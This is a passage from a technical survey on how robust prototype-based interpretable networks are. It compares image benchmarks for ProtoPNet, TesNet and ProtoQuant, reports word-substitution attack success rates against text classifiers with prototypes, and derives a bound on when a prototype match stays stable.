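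*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduced two scores that use labelled body parts. Consistency measures whether a prototype matches the same part, such as the beak, in different images. Stability measures whether it matches the same part before and after a disturbance. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* compares models on both scores, with random noise as the disturbance. ProtoPNet scores 24.9% for consistency and 58.9% for stability, while TesNet scores 63.1% and 66.1%. Random noise, without any deliberate attack, therefore moves some of ProtoPNet's matches to another part.

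In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) use a harder benchmark that modifies part of an image and measures how the explanation and prediction change. ProtoQuant learns a fixed vocabulary of prototype vectors from the patch representations of a frozen, pretrained network. The table includes versions of ProtoQuant built on two networks, and InfoDisent, another prototype model for pretrained networks. Lower values are better in the three "change" columns.

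| Network | Change in score | Change in location | Change in rank | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| TesNet | 3.4 | 16.0 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| ProtoViT | 2.9 | 21.7 | 1.3 | 85.4 | 82.8 |
| InfoDisent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 13.7 | 83.7 | 67.2 |
| ProtoQuant (ConvNeXt) | 6.8 | 11.7 | 0.3 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| ProtoQuant (DeiT) | 0.1 | 20.3 | 0.2 | 85.2 | 84.9 |

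ProtoQuant's predictions are the most stable, and its prototypes keep almost the same order of importance. In the DeiT version, however, the matched location moves about as much as in older networks. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate methods of drawing the location, but the match itself may have moved. The ProtoPNet figures also need checking, because the paper's ProtoTree row has the same values except for the change in location.

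Part of ProtoQuant's stability may come from how it turns similarity into a score. It multiplies the cosine between a patch and each prototype by a constant and applies softmax. If the constant is 50 and the two best cosines are 0.8 and 0.5, the best prototype scores 0.9999997. If its cosine falls to 0.7, it still scores 0.99995. The representation can therefore move considerably while the score barely changes. The score's gradient is also close to zero in this range, which weakens gradient-based attacks, so a stronger test would target the cosines directly.

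### Prototype networks for text

In text classification, prototypes seem to make predictions harder to attack. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, added a layer of learned prototypes to three language models and compared them with the same models without prototypes. They tested the models on news articles, encyclopedia entries and film reviews, using five existing attacks that replaced words or altered characters while largely preserving the meaning.

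In every comparison, attacks succeeded less often against prototype networks with the best settings than against models without prototypes. For example, adding prototypes to the language model BERT lowered the success rate of one word-replacement attack from 99.9% to 79.8% on film reviews and from 61.3% to 41.0% on encyclopedia entries.

The researchers chose these settings for their robustness, which favours the prototype networks. The advantage in success rate remained when they averaged over all settings. A second test reused altered texts that had fooled other models. In that test, prototype networks were more accurate than plain models in 93.7% of conditions at their best, but in only 31.2% on average. Plain models trained on altered texts beat the prototype networks in 71.2% of conditions.

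The networks were easier to attack when they had very few prototypes, or when training pulled texts more strongly towards their nearest prototype. This agrees with evidence from images that tight clusters do not guarantee robustness. The attack success rates concern predictions, so they do not show whether the explanations were equally robust.

### How a wrong class and a wrong explanation are related

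In the networks discussed here, the class depends only on the prototype scores. If a change to the input alters the class, at least one score must have changed, and a complete explanation would show it. In an example from Sourati and colleagues, an attack replaced "saint" with "street" in a short biography. The network then classified the person as a place, and its two most important prototypes changed from people to places. The prediction was wrong, but the explanation showed how the network had reached it.

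Hidden triggers can also change the class while the displayed explanation stays plausible, because a user sees only a few prototypes and not what caused their scores. Conversely, the explanation can change while the prediction stays correct, as with the head on the stomach, because many different sets of scores lead to the same class. Both patterns appear in the benchmark results for newer networks. InfoDisent's accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points while its matches hardly moved, whereas the DeiT version of ProtoQuant lost only 0.4 points while its matches moved considerably.

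A guarantee for the class therefore does not cover the explanation. Suppose a prototype scores s₁ at its best position in an image and s₂ at the next best. If a change to the image alters every patch score by at most t, the match is sure to stay in place only if

2t < s₁ − s₂.

In the penguin example from the previous section, the class cannot change while t is below about 1.45. If s₁ and s₂ differ by 0.5, the match can change once t reaches 0.25, long before the class can. If they differ by 4, the match cannot change until t reaches 2, so the class can change first.

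Dividing the smaller of the two limits on t by the greatest rate at which patch scores can change with the image would give a radius within which neither the class nor the location of the match changes. The matched parts could still be unrelated within that radius, such as a bird's eye and a car headlight.
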